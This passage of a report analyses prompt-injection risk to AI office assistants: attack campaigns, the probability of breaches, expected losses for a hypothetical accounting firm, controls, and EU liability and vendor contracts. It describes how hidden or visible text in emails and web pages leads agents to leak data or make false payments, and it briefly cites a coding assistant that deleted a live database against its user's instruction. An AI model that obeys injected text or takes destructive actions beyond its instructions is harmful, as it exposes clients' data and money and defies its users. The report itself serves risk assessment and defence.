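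Some attempts are clearly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security firm Zscaler found two campaigns, a payment scam posing as software documentation and a fake cryptocurrency service. Both manipulated search rankings so that agents would find their pages. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum about recent email attacks that put the injection in a message's plain-text version, which the recipient's mail program does not display.

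Criminals can also buy tools for attacking agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools on underground forums that generate hostile emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. One such invitation entered the victim's calendar without anyone accepting it. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would act on the text in one of the PDFs. It also thinks most criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

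Evidence of harm is scarcer. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims in May. When OWASP revised its list of the ten main risks in language-model applications that summer, it compared a vote among practitioners with incident records. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident records alone.

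Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that fewer clean exploits reach a public database because security teams fight injection hard. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals had not yet bothered to try it, or if victims had not noticed. The records come from public vulnerability databases, which mostly list product flaws rather than companies that lost data, so they are weak evidence for or against harm.

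Many reports also mix prompt injection with attacks on the software supply chain, in which someone tampers with a package that other programs use. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* bases its headline on OWASP's view that injection bears on six of ten categories of agent risk, but that count doesn't measure the share of failures injection causes. One of the worst cases in the article involved LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks rely on. In March 2026, an automated attack program stole the credential for publishing it and released two versions with a backdoor, which were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. The publisher of another package, postmark-mcp, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that sent data out. The example below leaves out such attacks because they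 don't have to deceive a model, and a firm defends itself against them by controlling which packages it installs.

### One attempt and a hundred

Suppose each hostile email has a probability *p* of making the assistant obey it. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th email.

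This is why Willison called a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless". He is right if one theft is as bad as a hundred. But if every email would otherwise have worked, the filter cuts the expected number of successes from a hundred to one, and most firms would gladly pay for that. Reducing *p* from 1% to 0.2% lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 18%, but an attacker can bring it back to 63% by sending 500 emails instead of 100.

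Real attempts are not independent. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reports a small test at Forcepoint. He built an email summariser without safeguards and sent it a message with 472 characters of instructions hidden from the recipient. In all ten runs, the summary gave the attacker's invoice total, more than five times the real one, and did not mention the hidden text. Gibney had set the model's randomness to zero, so the ten runs were nearly repeats of a single trial.

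If an attacker sends a hundred copies of a message that has a 1% chance of working on this model, the chance of at least one success is about 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if the attempts were independent. But if one copy works, they probably all do, so the expected number of successes is one in both cases. Ten different messages sent ten times each fall in between, with a 9.6% chance of at least one success. When attempts succeed or fail together, breaches are therefore rarer but much larger, which matters to a firm that could survive losing one client's file but not all of them.

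The probability of success on each attempt also changes over time. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If an attacker learns from fifty failures at 1% and makes the next fifty attempts at 3%, that chance is 87%, compared with 63% if all hundred attempts stay at 1%. If the vendor instead patches the assistant after the fiftieth attempt and *p* drops to 0.1%, the chance is 42%, nearly all of it from the attempts before the patch.

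If an attacker practises on his own account, the firm cannot see his failed attempts. The first email the firm receives may then be one that works half the time, as the restructuring email did in OpenAI's test.

### An expected loss for 500 people

We assume the accounting firm has 500 employees. Its assistant reads their incoming mail and the client files, and it can open web pages and make payments. Every figure in this table is an assumption except the last row, which is the product of the five above it.

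| | Data theft | False payment | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (assumed) | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Chance that the model obeys (assumed) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the assistant has the access the attacker needs (assumed) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that nobody stops it in time (assumed) | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Cost of one incident (assumed) | £200,000 | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected loss a year | £54,000 | £9,000 | £1,000 |

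The access needed to steal data includes some way to send it out, but an attack that plants a false answer needs only someone to read it. For example, a hostile email could put the wrong filing date in an employee's summary, and she could then give that date to a client.

The total of £64,000 a year is an average, and the loss in almost any single year would be very different. If the attempts were independent, the firm would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one harmful incident in a year, and it would lose nothing in years without one.

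The weakest assumption is the number of attempts, because none of the studies above measured how many hostile emails an ordinary firm receives. With ten a year in the same proportions, the expected loss would be £6,400, and with a thousand it would be £640,000. The 1% rate is also uncertain, since developers' own tests give rates well below and well above it. The £64,000 estimate is therefore too uncertain to budget on. The calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards, because an error in the number of attempts changes every result by the same factor.

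### Exposure before anyone reports a flaw

The 1% is also an average over very different weeks. For much of the year, perhaps nobody has an attack that works against the assistant. Then somebody finds one, and it may work nearly every time until the vendor blocks it.

Published fix times start when a researcher reports a flaw, but customers are exposed from the day the vendor ships it. In this example, we assume that the flaw was in the assistant for 180 days before the report and that the vendor then took 81 days to fix it, as OpenAI did with ZombieAgent. We also assume a 0.1% chance each day that someone uses the flaw successfully against this firm.

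| Period | Days | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 180 (assumed) | 16.5% |
| From report to fix | 81 | 7.8% |
| Both | 261 | 23.0% |

On these figures, a vendor that halved its repair time to 40 days would reduce the firm's total exposure only from 23.0% to 19.8%. Finding the flaw 90 days sooner would help more, reducing it to 15.7%. This is a reason for vendors to search for attacks themselves, as OpenAI does.

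But the daily risk may change over time. An obscure flaw may pose little risk for months because nobody has thought of it, then become dangerous once a related attack is public. Radware reported ZombieAgent eight days after it published ShadowLeak, and anyone else who read about ShadowLeak could have started looking for the same way round the fix. If the daily chance before the report is 0.01%, the total falls to 9.4%, and most of it comes from the repair period. The firm usually learns of the flaw after both periods have ended, so it cannot tell which estimate is more accurate.

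### Four controls and what they take away

The firm can change the access, detection and cost rows of its table without relying on the model. The next table shows the effects of four controls, first separately and then cumulatively. As before, the effects are assumptions.

| Control | Assumed effect | Loss a year with this control alone | Loss a year with this and all controls above |
|---|---|---|---|
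| None | – | £64,000 | £64,000 |
| Narrower access | A theft costs £50,000, not £200,000 | £23,500 | £23,500 |
| Blocked outbound channels | Stops 90% of thefts | £15,400 | £11,350 |
| Approval for payments | Stops 70% of false payments | £57,700 | £5,050 |
| Logging | Reduces the cost of thefts and false payments by a fifth | £51,400 | £4,240 |

With narrower access, the assistant can open only the files of clients the employee is currently working for, so a hijacked assistant exposes a few clients rather than hundreds. But an employee who asks which of the firm's clients a new tax rule affects will get an incomplete answer, and someone has to update the permissions whenever work moves to another employee. Narrower access also limits accidents that involve no attacker. In 2025, according to Help Net Security, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database after its user had told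 it to change nothing.

Of the four controls, blocking outbound channels has the largest effect on its own. The assumed figure is 90% rather than 100% because even OpenAI overlooked the page preview in its own product when it designed Lockdown Mode. Employees would also resent this control most, because the assistant could no longer look anything up on the live web or send a reply to a client. The firm could provide a second assistant with web access and no client files, but busy people would be tempted to paste client material into it.

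Approval can cost more than it saves. Suppose the assistant asks each employee to approve two actions every working day, and each approval takes fifteen seconds. Over 220 days, that comes to about 917 hours for the whole firm, or about £36,700 at an assumed £40 an hour, to prevent an expected £6,300 of false payments. If the assistant asks for approval only when a payment goes to a new account, and the firm handles ten such requests a day at a minute each, the cost falls to about £1,500. People are also more likely to read a request they seldom see. However, the narrower rule would miss an attacker whose account is already on the supplier list.

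Logging doesn't stop the first theft, but it helps the firm work out which clients to warn, which passwords to change and whether the same message reached other employees. In its round-up of cases from April to June 2026, OWASP likewise tells defenders to monitor what agents do as well as constrain their tools and credentials. Employees wouldn't notice any loss, but someone has to read the logs, and the firm has to protect the recorded prompts and answers as one more store of client data.

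The firm might also strip invisible text from incoming mail. Gibney recommends giving the model only the text the recipient can see, which would have stopped his own attack with almost no downside for users. This filtering would not stop an injection written in visible text. In Unit 42's data on web pages, visible plain text was the most common way to deliver injections, at 37.8%, and an attacker whose email passes for ordinary correspondence does not need to hide anything.

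Together, the four controls in the table remove about 93% of the expected loss. If the model obeyed ten times as often, they would remove the same share, cutting the loss from £640,000 to £42,400. A firm can therefore see that these controls are worth considering before it knows how often its model obeys. The weakness in this reasoning is that a new exploit may defeat a control as well as the model. If the exploit uses an outbound channel that the firm forgot, the second control stops none of those thefts. None of the four controls reduces the loss from false answers, so its share of the expected loss rises from under 2% to almost a quarter.

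### Beyond the firm's reach

The vendor chooses the model and can replace it at any time. A new version may resist attacks better or worse, and the firm can do little to check beyond sending itself test emails. Even if 300 varied test emails all failed, the firm could only just rule out an attack success rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%), and the test would cover only attacks the firm already knew about.

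Much of the evidence is also on the vendor's servers, as it was in several of the ChatGPT attacks. A firm that cannot see it may be unable to establish whether it was breached, even where the law requires it to report a breach. The vendor can see how many hostile messages its assistant processes across all customers and how often the model obeys them, so it could fill in the top two rows of the firm's table far better than the firm can. But it doesn't know what a stolen file would cost this firm or whether an employee would have caught a false payment. The firm is better placed to fill in the remaining rows, though it cannot turn them into an amount of money without the vendor's two.

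Nobody's figures include undisclosed flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model and limiting what they could reach through it. The accounting firm can do this for its files and payments, but not for a storage area that its vendor shares between customers, because it has no way of knowing that the storage area exists.

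## What European Union law asks of vendors and deployers

Suppose the accounting firm is in Dublin, where European Union (EU) law applies. In autumn 2026, a researcher shows the vendor that a hostile email can make the vendor's assistant send out client data inside a web address, and the vendor patches that path. In February 2027, a criminal uses a variant that encodes the data in the order in which the assistant opens a set of addresses, as ZombieAgent did with ChatGPT. The attack leaks the tax records of several hundred clients, including both private individuals and companies.

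Five EU laws are relevant to this leak. The Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 Directive cover security, the Product Liability Directive covers compensation, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the AI Act mainly covers uses of AI that the EU considers high-risk. Several of the most relevant duties do not start until December 2027.

### Known vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

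The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, when most of the act applies, manufacturers may sell such products only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". They must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products regularly and supply security updates, normally free of charge. This support must last at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

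It is unclear whether the February variant would count as a known vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product, and an exploitable one as one that an adversary could use effectively in practice. The answer depends on whether the weakness is the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email, which the vendor knew about before the product went on sale, or the specific path through the order of the addresses, which the vendor learned of only after the theft.

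The broad reading, applied strictly, would keep every AI agent that reads outside text off the market, since no leading vendor claims to have eliminated prompt injection. A court would probably hesitate to apply it that strictly. Under the narrow reading, a vendor could treat every variant as a new problem, even one that closely resembled the last.

The Act allows a position in between, because the requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidance on this in July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the guidance accepts that manufacturers cannot eliminate risk entirely, but it allows them to sell a product only if they have sufficiently addressed the residual risks. They may not use their own risk tolerance or costs to decide what is sufficient. If the available measures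 are not enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

For an assistant, this favours defences that restrict its actions, such as limits on what it can send out. The Act also requires a secure default configuration, so a vendor that left a protection like Lockdown Mode off by default would have to justify that choice. The vendor could argue, as OpenAI does, that most users do not need the protection, but that argument is weaker for a version sold to firms that handle tax records.

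Orrick reports that, under the guidance, repeating the same tests at intervals is not enough, and manufacturers must review whether new threats require new tests. A vendor that checked its autumn patch only against the researcher's original email, and not against variants, would struggle to meet this standard.

### Reporting an attack

The duty to report attacks started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to limit the damage.

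A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The researcher's report in autumn 2026 would therefore not have triggered the duty to report. ShadowLeak and EchoLeak would not have triggered it either, since nobody is known to have used them against a real victim. Vendors may report such flaws voluntarily.

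The February theft meets the definition, but the deadlines start only when the vendor becomes aware of it. The reporting rules do not expressly require a vendor to search its old records for thefts after it fixes a flaw, so a vendor that doesn't search may never have to report them.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed, including a description, the severity, the impact and any help users need to protect themselves. Microsoft's one-sentence record of EchoLeak contained less than this. Neither that record nor the list of required information includes when the flaw first appeared or what traces an attack would leave.

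### Hosted assistants and NIS2

All these duties apply only if the assistant is a product under the Act, and a purely hosted one probably isn't. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that under the Commission's guidance, software that users only access remotely is not a product with digital elements. A web application used only through a browser is therefore outside the Act, unless it supports the functions of a covered product. The Act does cover apps and browser extensions that users install.

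If a vendor supplies an app, the Act also covers the servers the app relies on. It applies to "remote data processing" by software that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for, if the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. An assistant's app probably could not answer questions without the vendor's servers. On this reading, the Act should cover ChatGPT's desktop program and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including the hosted software they depend on.

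The Act could therefore cover a server flaw at one vendor but not the same flaw at another, just because the first vendor also offers an app. If the vendor offers an app but the firm's employees use only the browser, the firm would still benefit, because the vendor would have to secure the shared servers for its app users. It is unclear whether the firm would also count as a user whom the vendor must inform about an attack. The guidance does not bind courts, and no court can have applied the Act's main requirements, because they have not taken effect yet.

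The Act is also difficult to apply to small developers, many of whom build their applications on another company's model. Its introductory text excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The developer must take care that third-party components do not compromise its product, but it is unclear how far this duty extends to a model that the developer can reach only over the internet and cannot inspect.

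The main requirements do not apply to a product that was on the market before 11 December 2027 unless the vendor substantially modifies it after that date. Addleshaw Goddard notes that even a security update can count as a substantial modification if it creates risks the original assessment did not foresee, for example by changing data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach. A new connector might well do both, so vendors that keep adding features may not keep this exemption for long. Orrick, however, reads the guidance as not requiring the whole product to comply after such a change.

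The Act leaves cloud services such as hosted software to NIS2, a 2022 EU directive that covers cloud providers of medium size and above. NIS2 regulates how these providers manage their security, including their handling of vulnerabilities and suppliers. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. But NIS2 doesn't prohibit offering a service with known exploitable vulnerabilities or set a minimum support period.

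NIS2 also does less to ensure that the accounting firm hears about the leak. Where appropriate, a provider must tell its customers about a significant incident that is likely to disrupt the service. An assistant can leak tax records without any disruption, so this duty may not apply. The firm would normally have no NIS2 duties of its own, because accountancy is not among the listed sectors. A large hospital using the same assistant would have such duties, and would have to consider its vendor's security as part of its own risk management.

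### Product liability and the state of the art

The firm will want the vendor to pay for the leak. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, a date settled by an official correction in May 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products.

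The new directive clearly treats hosted software as a product. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, the text as it stood shortly before signature), software is a product whether the customer stores it on a device or reaches it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is its manufacturer. A vendor could therefore be outside the Cyber Resilience Act and still be liable under the directive.

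The firm's assistant went on sale before 9 December 2026, but a later software update could move it from the old directive to the new one. If the vendor substantially modifies a product through an update, the recitals treat it as placed on the market at the time of the update. A court would have to decide whether a new model or connector in January 2027 was such a modification. Vendors and customers have no earlier judgments under the new directive to go by, because no court could have applied it before it took effect.

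A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the recitals, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and a warning cannot make a defective product safe. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels alone would therefore not protect it from liability. But releasing a patch does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

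An outsider would find it hard to prove a defect in a vendor's hosted system, so the directive gives claimants some help. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the vendor refuses. It must also presume one if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it, or if the system breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage that occurred. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

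Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer remains in control as long as it can supply updates, as every vendor of a hosted assistant can.

That leaves the vendor with the state-of-the-art defence, which succeeds if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the vendor's control. This would be difficult to show for a variant, because the researcher had already reported the first path and Radware had already published the same kind of variant in ZombieAgent. It also doesn't help the vendor that its own staff missed the defect, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered it.

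The vendor could not support this defence with David C's warning that prompt injection may never be fully fixed either, because the defence depends on whether a defect could be discovered, not whether it could be repaired. The vendor could use the warning earlier in the case, to argue that the public is not entitled to expect complete resistance to such attacks. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions, so the outcome could differ between countries.

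The criminal's involvement does not reduce the vendor's liability, although the injured person's fault can. The vendor would be in a weak position if the directive covered the leak as a type of damage.

### Who can claim, and for what

The firm cannot recover anything under the directive because only natural persons can be compensated. Its private clients are eligible, but only for death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. The recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data. Under the recitals, purely economic losses and breaches of privacy also do not create liability on their own.

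The table applies these rules to several harms that a prompt injection could cause, assuming that the claimant can prove a defect.

| Harm | Claim under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's client records leak | No | The firm is a company, and a leak is not covered damage |
| A private client's tax file leaks | No | Loss of privacy alone is not enough |
| The leak causes a client medically recognised psychological harm | Possibly | This counts as personal injury, but the client must establish the cause |
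| The assistant deletes the firm's working files | No | The directive excludes data used for professional purposes |
| The assistant deletes a person's family photographs | Yes, if recovery costs money or is impossible | The data are private |
| The assistant pays a false invoice | No | The loss is purely economic |
| Altered memory leads to medical advice that injures a user | Possibly | Personal injury is covered, but information itself is not a product |

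The last row resembles Radware's demonstration with ChatGPT's memory. A court would have to decide whether the harmful answer was information, like the content of an e-book, or a result of defective software.

A vendor cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person under this directive. The directive leaves other legal claims intact. The firm can seek compensation for its own losses mainly through its contract with the vendor, which may cap the vendor's liability.

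### When an assistant is high-risk

The AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, usually the vendor, from the deployer that uses it. Its most demanding security rules apply to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses that can make a stand-alone system high-risk. The risk category depends mainly on the system's purpose rather than on how much damage a leak would do, so an assistant that summarises an accounting firm's mail would normally not qualify as high-risk, even if the mail contains tax files.

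The same assistant could become high-risk if the firm used it to rank job applicants. An applicant could hide an instruction in his CV, as in David C's example, and the attack would affect an employment decision. The Act exempts some minor preparatory tasks, so the classification would depend largely on how far the assistant influenced the decision. In July 2026, the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft, according to Paul, Weiss.

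Even for recruitment, the high-risk duties would not apply in February 2027, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* guide lists a twelve-month delay, to 2 August 2028. Courts and regulators have therefore had no occasion to enforce these duties.

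Article 15, in the version adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make a model err. It does not use the term "prompt injection", but a hostile CV seems to fit the general description. The word "appropriate" leaves open how often an attack may succeed. If the system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and the vendor formally demonstrates compliance with that Act's security requirements, the law treats the system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

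Under Article 26, a firm that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs under the firm's control for at least six months. If the firm has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties would give the firm some of the records it lacked in the earlier examples, though only those the vendor lets it keep.

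Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An accounting firm that set up a general office assistant to rank job applicants might therefore take on the provider's duties under Article 15, although it cannot retrain the model. The original vendor must normally cooperate with the new provider, unless it clearly told customers not to turn its system into a high-risk one. It is unsettled how much a customer has to do before ordinary use becomes a change of purpose.

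The Act separately regulates companies that provide general-purpose models, the large models on which assistants run. Since 2 August 2025, these companies have had to document their models and give information to businesses that build on them. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks, they must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The testing may improve an assistant's resistance to injections, but the security duty mainly protects the model and its infrastructure from theft or tampering. It does not guarantee that a product built on the model will keep the accounting firm's mail confidential. A vendor that builds its assistant on another company's model usually does not have these duties.

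Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a wider role in enforcement. This could make supervision of large vendors more consistent, but it would not make an ordinary office assistant high-risk.

### Personal data and the firm's own duties

The firm's most immediate duties after the February 2027 leak come from the GDPR. The accounting firm would usually be the controller of its clients' records, meaning that it decides why and how to process the personal data in them. The vendor would usually be the processor, which handles that data on the firm's behalf. If the vendor used the records for its own purposes, such as training a model, it would become a controller for that use. The GDPR protects information about individuals, so it covers the private clients and the people named in a company's files, but not the company's own financial secrets.

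Under Article 28, the firm may use only a vendor that offers sufficient guarantees of security, and the two must have a written contract. Article 32 requires both to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the costs. The vendor's measures would include testing its patch and protecting the servers, and the firm's would include limiting which files the assistant can read and turning off data routes that employees do not need.

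In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax authority that a successful attack does not prove that these measures were inadequate. It also held that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate, and that a person's well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. The case did not involve an AI assistant, so it leaves open what a firm should do about a class of attacks that nobody can eliminate.

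The six cyber agencies' advice against using agents for sensitive tasks makes the firm's position harder to defend. A regulator could ask why the firm had connected an agent to its tax files, and why it had not used a restricted mode if the vendor offered one. The firm could reply that the vendor had sold the assistant for office work and had just patched the known flaw. It is uncertain how a regulator would weigh these points, particularly for a small firm that could not test the patch. A warning on the assistant is evidence under the GDPR that the firm knew of the risk, though it does not excuse the vendor under product liability law.

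Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from when it learns of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. Stolen tax records would often pose a high risk, since they can contain income, addresses and identity numbers.

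The GDPR requires the vendor to tell the firm about a breach, but a vulnerability alone does not trigger that duty. When the vendor fixed the first flaw in autumn 2026, it knew of no theft, so the GDPR did not clearly require it to tell the firm, and the firm had no reason to reconsider its settings. In February, the firm might learn of the leak from a client whose details had appeared online. It would then have 72 hours to report the attack, though most of the evidence would be on the vendor's servers. The firm could report in stages, and the vendor would have to help, but the firm would still depend on how quickly the vendor searched its records.

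Article 82 of the GDPR lets individuals claim compensation for financial and emotional harm caused by a breach of the regulation. They can claim from the firm, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. They can also claim from the vendor if it failed in a processor's duties, such as security, or acted against the firm's instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, an individual can recover the full amount from either, and a firm that pays in full can recover the vendor's share. This is the firm's clearest route under EU law to make the vendor contribute, but it covers only compensation paid to individuals, not the firm's own lost business or staff time.

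### The United States

In the United States, vendors' and deployers' obligations come mainly from contract, negligence and consumer protection law. The firm's claim against the vendor would start with the contract. The economic loss rule could limit a negligence claim, because many states restrict such claims for purely financial losses between parties that have a contract. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can take action against companies for unfair security practices or misleading security claims, so vendors have reason to be careful about what they promise. Every state also requires notice to residents after certain leaks of personal data. The business that owns the data usually has to notify them, and its service provider has to notify the business, much as under the GDPR.

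### Duties and gaps

The table sets out the EU duties in the order in which the firm and the vendor would meet them.

| Stage | Vendor | Deploying firm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying and choosing the assistant | Cyber Resilience Act from 11 December 2027 if it supplies installed software; NIS2 for medium-sized and larger cloud providers; GDPR security duties | GDPR duties to choose a suitable vendor and limit the risk | No ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities for a browser-only assistant |
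| After the first patch | Publish details and keep testing, where the Cyber Resilience Act applies | Keep security measures appropriate | No express duty to publish when the flaw appeared or what traces an attack leaves |
| After the theft | Cyber Resilience Act or NIS2 reports to authorities; GDPR notice to the firm | GDPR notice to the regulator within 72 hours, and to clients if the risk is high | Deadlines start with awareness, and the thief may leave few signs |
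| Private clients' losses | GDPR compensation if the vendor failed in its own duties | GDPR compensation unless the firm proves that it was in no way responsible | Product liability does not cover the leak itself |
| Company clients' losses | Usually no direct duty under these laws | Contract and national law | Neither the GDPR nor product liability normally gives a company a claim |
| The firm's own losses | Contract and national law | The firm pays whatever it cannot recover | These EU laws give the firm no general claim against the vendor |
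| High-risk use, such as ranking applicants | AI Act Article 15 from 2 December 2027 | AI Act Article 26 from the same date; Article 25 if the firm becomes the provider | Ordinary office assistants are outside these articles |

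## Contracts, insurance and the arguments over who should bear the loss

After the February leak, the accounting firm has to pay for an investigation, letters to several hundred clients and the staff time both require. EU law gives it no general claim against the vendor for these costs, so it has to rely mainly on its contract, which for a firm of this size is usually the vendor's standard terms.

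### What the vendors promise

Vendors often revise their terms. The wording discussed here comes from the Services Agreement that OpenAI published on 1 May 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, a newer version covering ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Business took effect on 1 January 2026. It has the same exceptions to the limit on liability (ConductAtlas, *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, still online in November 2026, date from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas.

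Microsoft spreads its terms over several documents. This report quotes the terms for online services as they stood in August 2026, and Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a clarification of the AI clauses on 15 November. The limit on liability is in a separate customer agreement. Law Insider, a library of contract clauses, reproduces that limit from undated copies, so Microsoft customers should check it against their own contracts.

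| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | Works materially as documented | None ("as is") | Service level agreements for many services |
| Security | Follows its own list of security measures | "No less than reasonable care" with customers' data | Duties in a data protection addendum |
| Limit on what it pays | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months for that product |
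| Claims by others that it takes on | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| What the customer answers for | Its agents' actions | "All activity under its account" | Any agent the customer creates |

OpenAI and Anthropic also add a data-processing addendum, where more of their security duties are likely to be.

OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee "that defects will be corrected". It has corrected every ChatGPT flaw described earlier, but this agreement would give a customer little to rely on if OpenAI stopped doing so. The promise that the service works as documented probably doesn't help either, because OpenAI warns on its help pages that data can still leak. The customer would have a better case if it could show that OpenAI had failed to follow its security measures. The customer may request the latest independent audit report on OpenAI's security policies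 and controls once a year, but such an audit would not normally measure how often the model follows instructions in a stranger's email.

The terms are even weaker for features in testing. OpenAI gives no warranty that content in a beta service "will be secure", and Microsoft offers previews "with all faults". A firm that tries new agent features early therefore takes on more of the risk when the vendor knows least about them.

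Microsoft's data protection addendum does not apply to Bing when a customer uses it as a service connected to another Microsoft product. SearchLeak sent stolen mail out through Bing. Microsoft's argument that this exclusion applied would be weak, since the employee had not chosen to use Bing, but the customer might have to dispute it.

### What the customer answers for

Under the section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the customer decides what access and authority to give agents and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The customer must also provide oversight suited to the task and take responsibility for payments. These terms override the main agreement where the two conflict.

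A lawyer for the firm could argue that an assistant following instructions in a criminal's email is not acting on the firm's behalf. OpenAI could reply that the assistant was carrying out an employee's request when it came across the email, and that the firm had chosen what the assistant could read. The clause doesn't mention prompt injection, and either reading is arguable.

The indemnities are a larger worry. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a third party's claim. All three vendors indemnify customers against certain intellectual property claims, but none of the terms cited here contains a similar promise for claims over a client's leaked tax file. The customer, however, must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to "Customer Content", which includes what employees put into ChatGPT and what it returns. If a client sued OpenAI over a leaked file, OpenAI might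 try to recover its losses from the firm. The firm would argue that the claim was about OpenAI's security rather than the firm's content.

Anthropic's customers make a similar promise about the data they supply, but it does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of the law. OpenAI's clause has no such exception. In the copy of Microsoft's agreement at Law Insider, customers have to defend Microsoft against claims that their use of a product broke the law or harmed someone. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, the limit on liability does not cover indemnities. A customer could therefore have to pay more than a year's fees, even though it normally could not recover more than that for a leak.

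Larger buyers can change some of these terms. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, drops the requirement that the customer indemnify OpenAI. It also lets government buyers leave within five business days of learning that OpenAI has materially weakened its security, whereas ordinary customers have five business days from the change itself. The liability limit of twelve months' fees remains, with added exceptions for fraud and for injury caused by negligence. This is only modest evidence of bargaining power, since American law generally prevents federal agencies from accepting open-ended indemnities.

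### A capped claim in figures

Suppose the firm pays £20 a month for each of its 500 employees, or £120,000 a year. The leak costs it £200,000, made up of £90,000 in direct costs, such as the investigation, and £110,000 in lost business. The table shows the most the firm could recover for this leak, and for one ten times as costly, if it proved a breach of contract. All the amounts are assumptions, and lawyers often disagree about which costs count as direct.

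| Basis of the claim | £200,000 loss | £2 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or Microsoft, any breach | £90,000 | £120,000 |
| OpenAI, ordinary breach | £90,000 | £120,000 |
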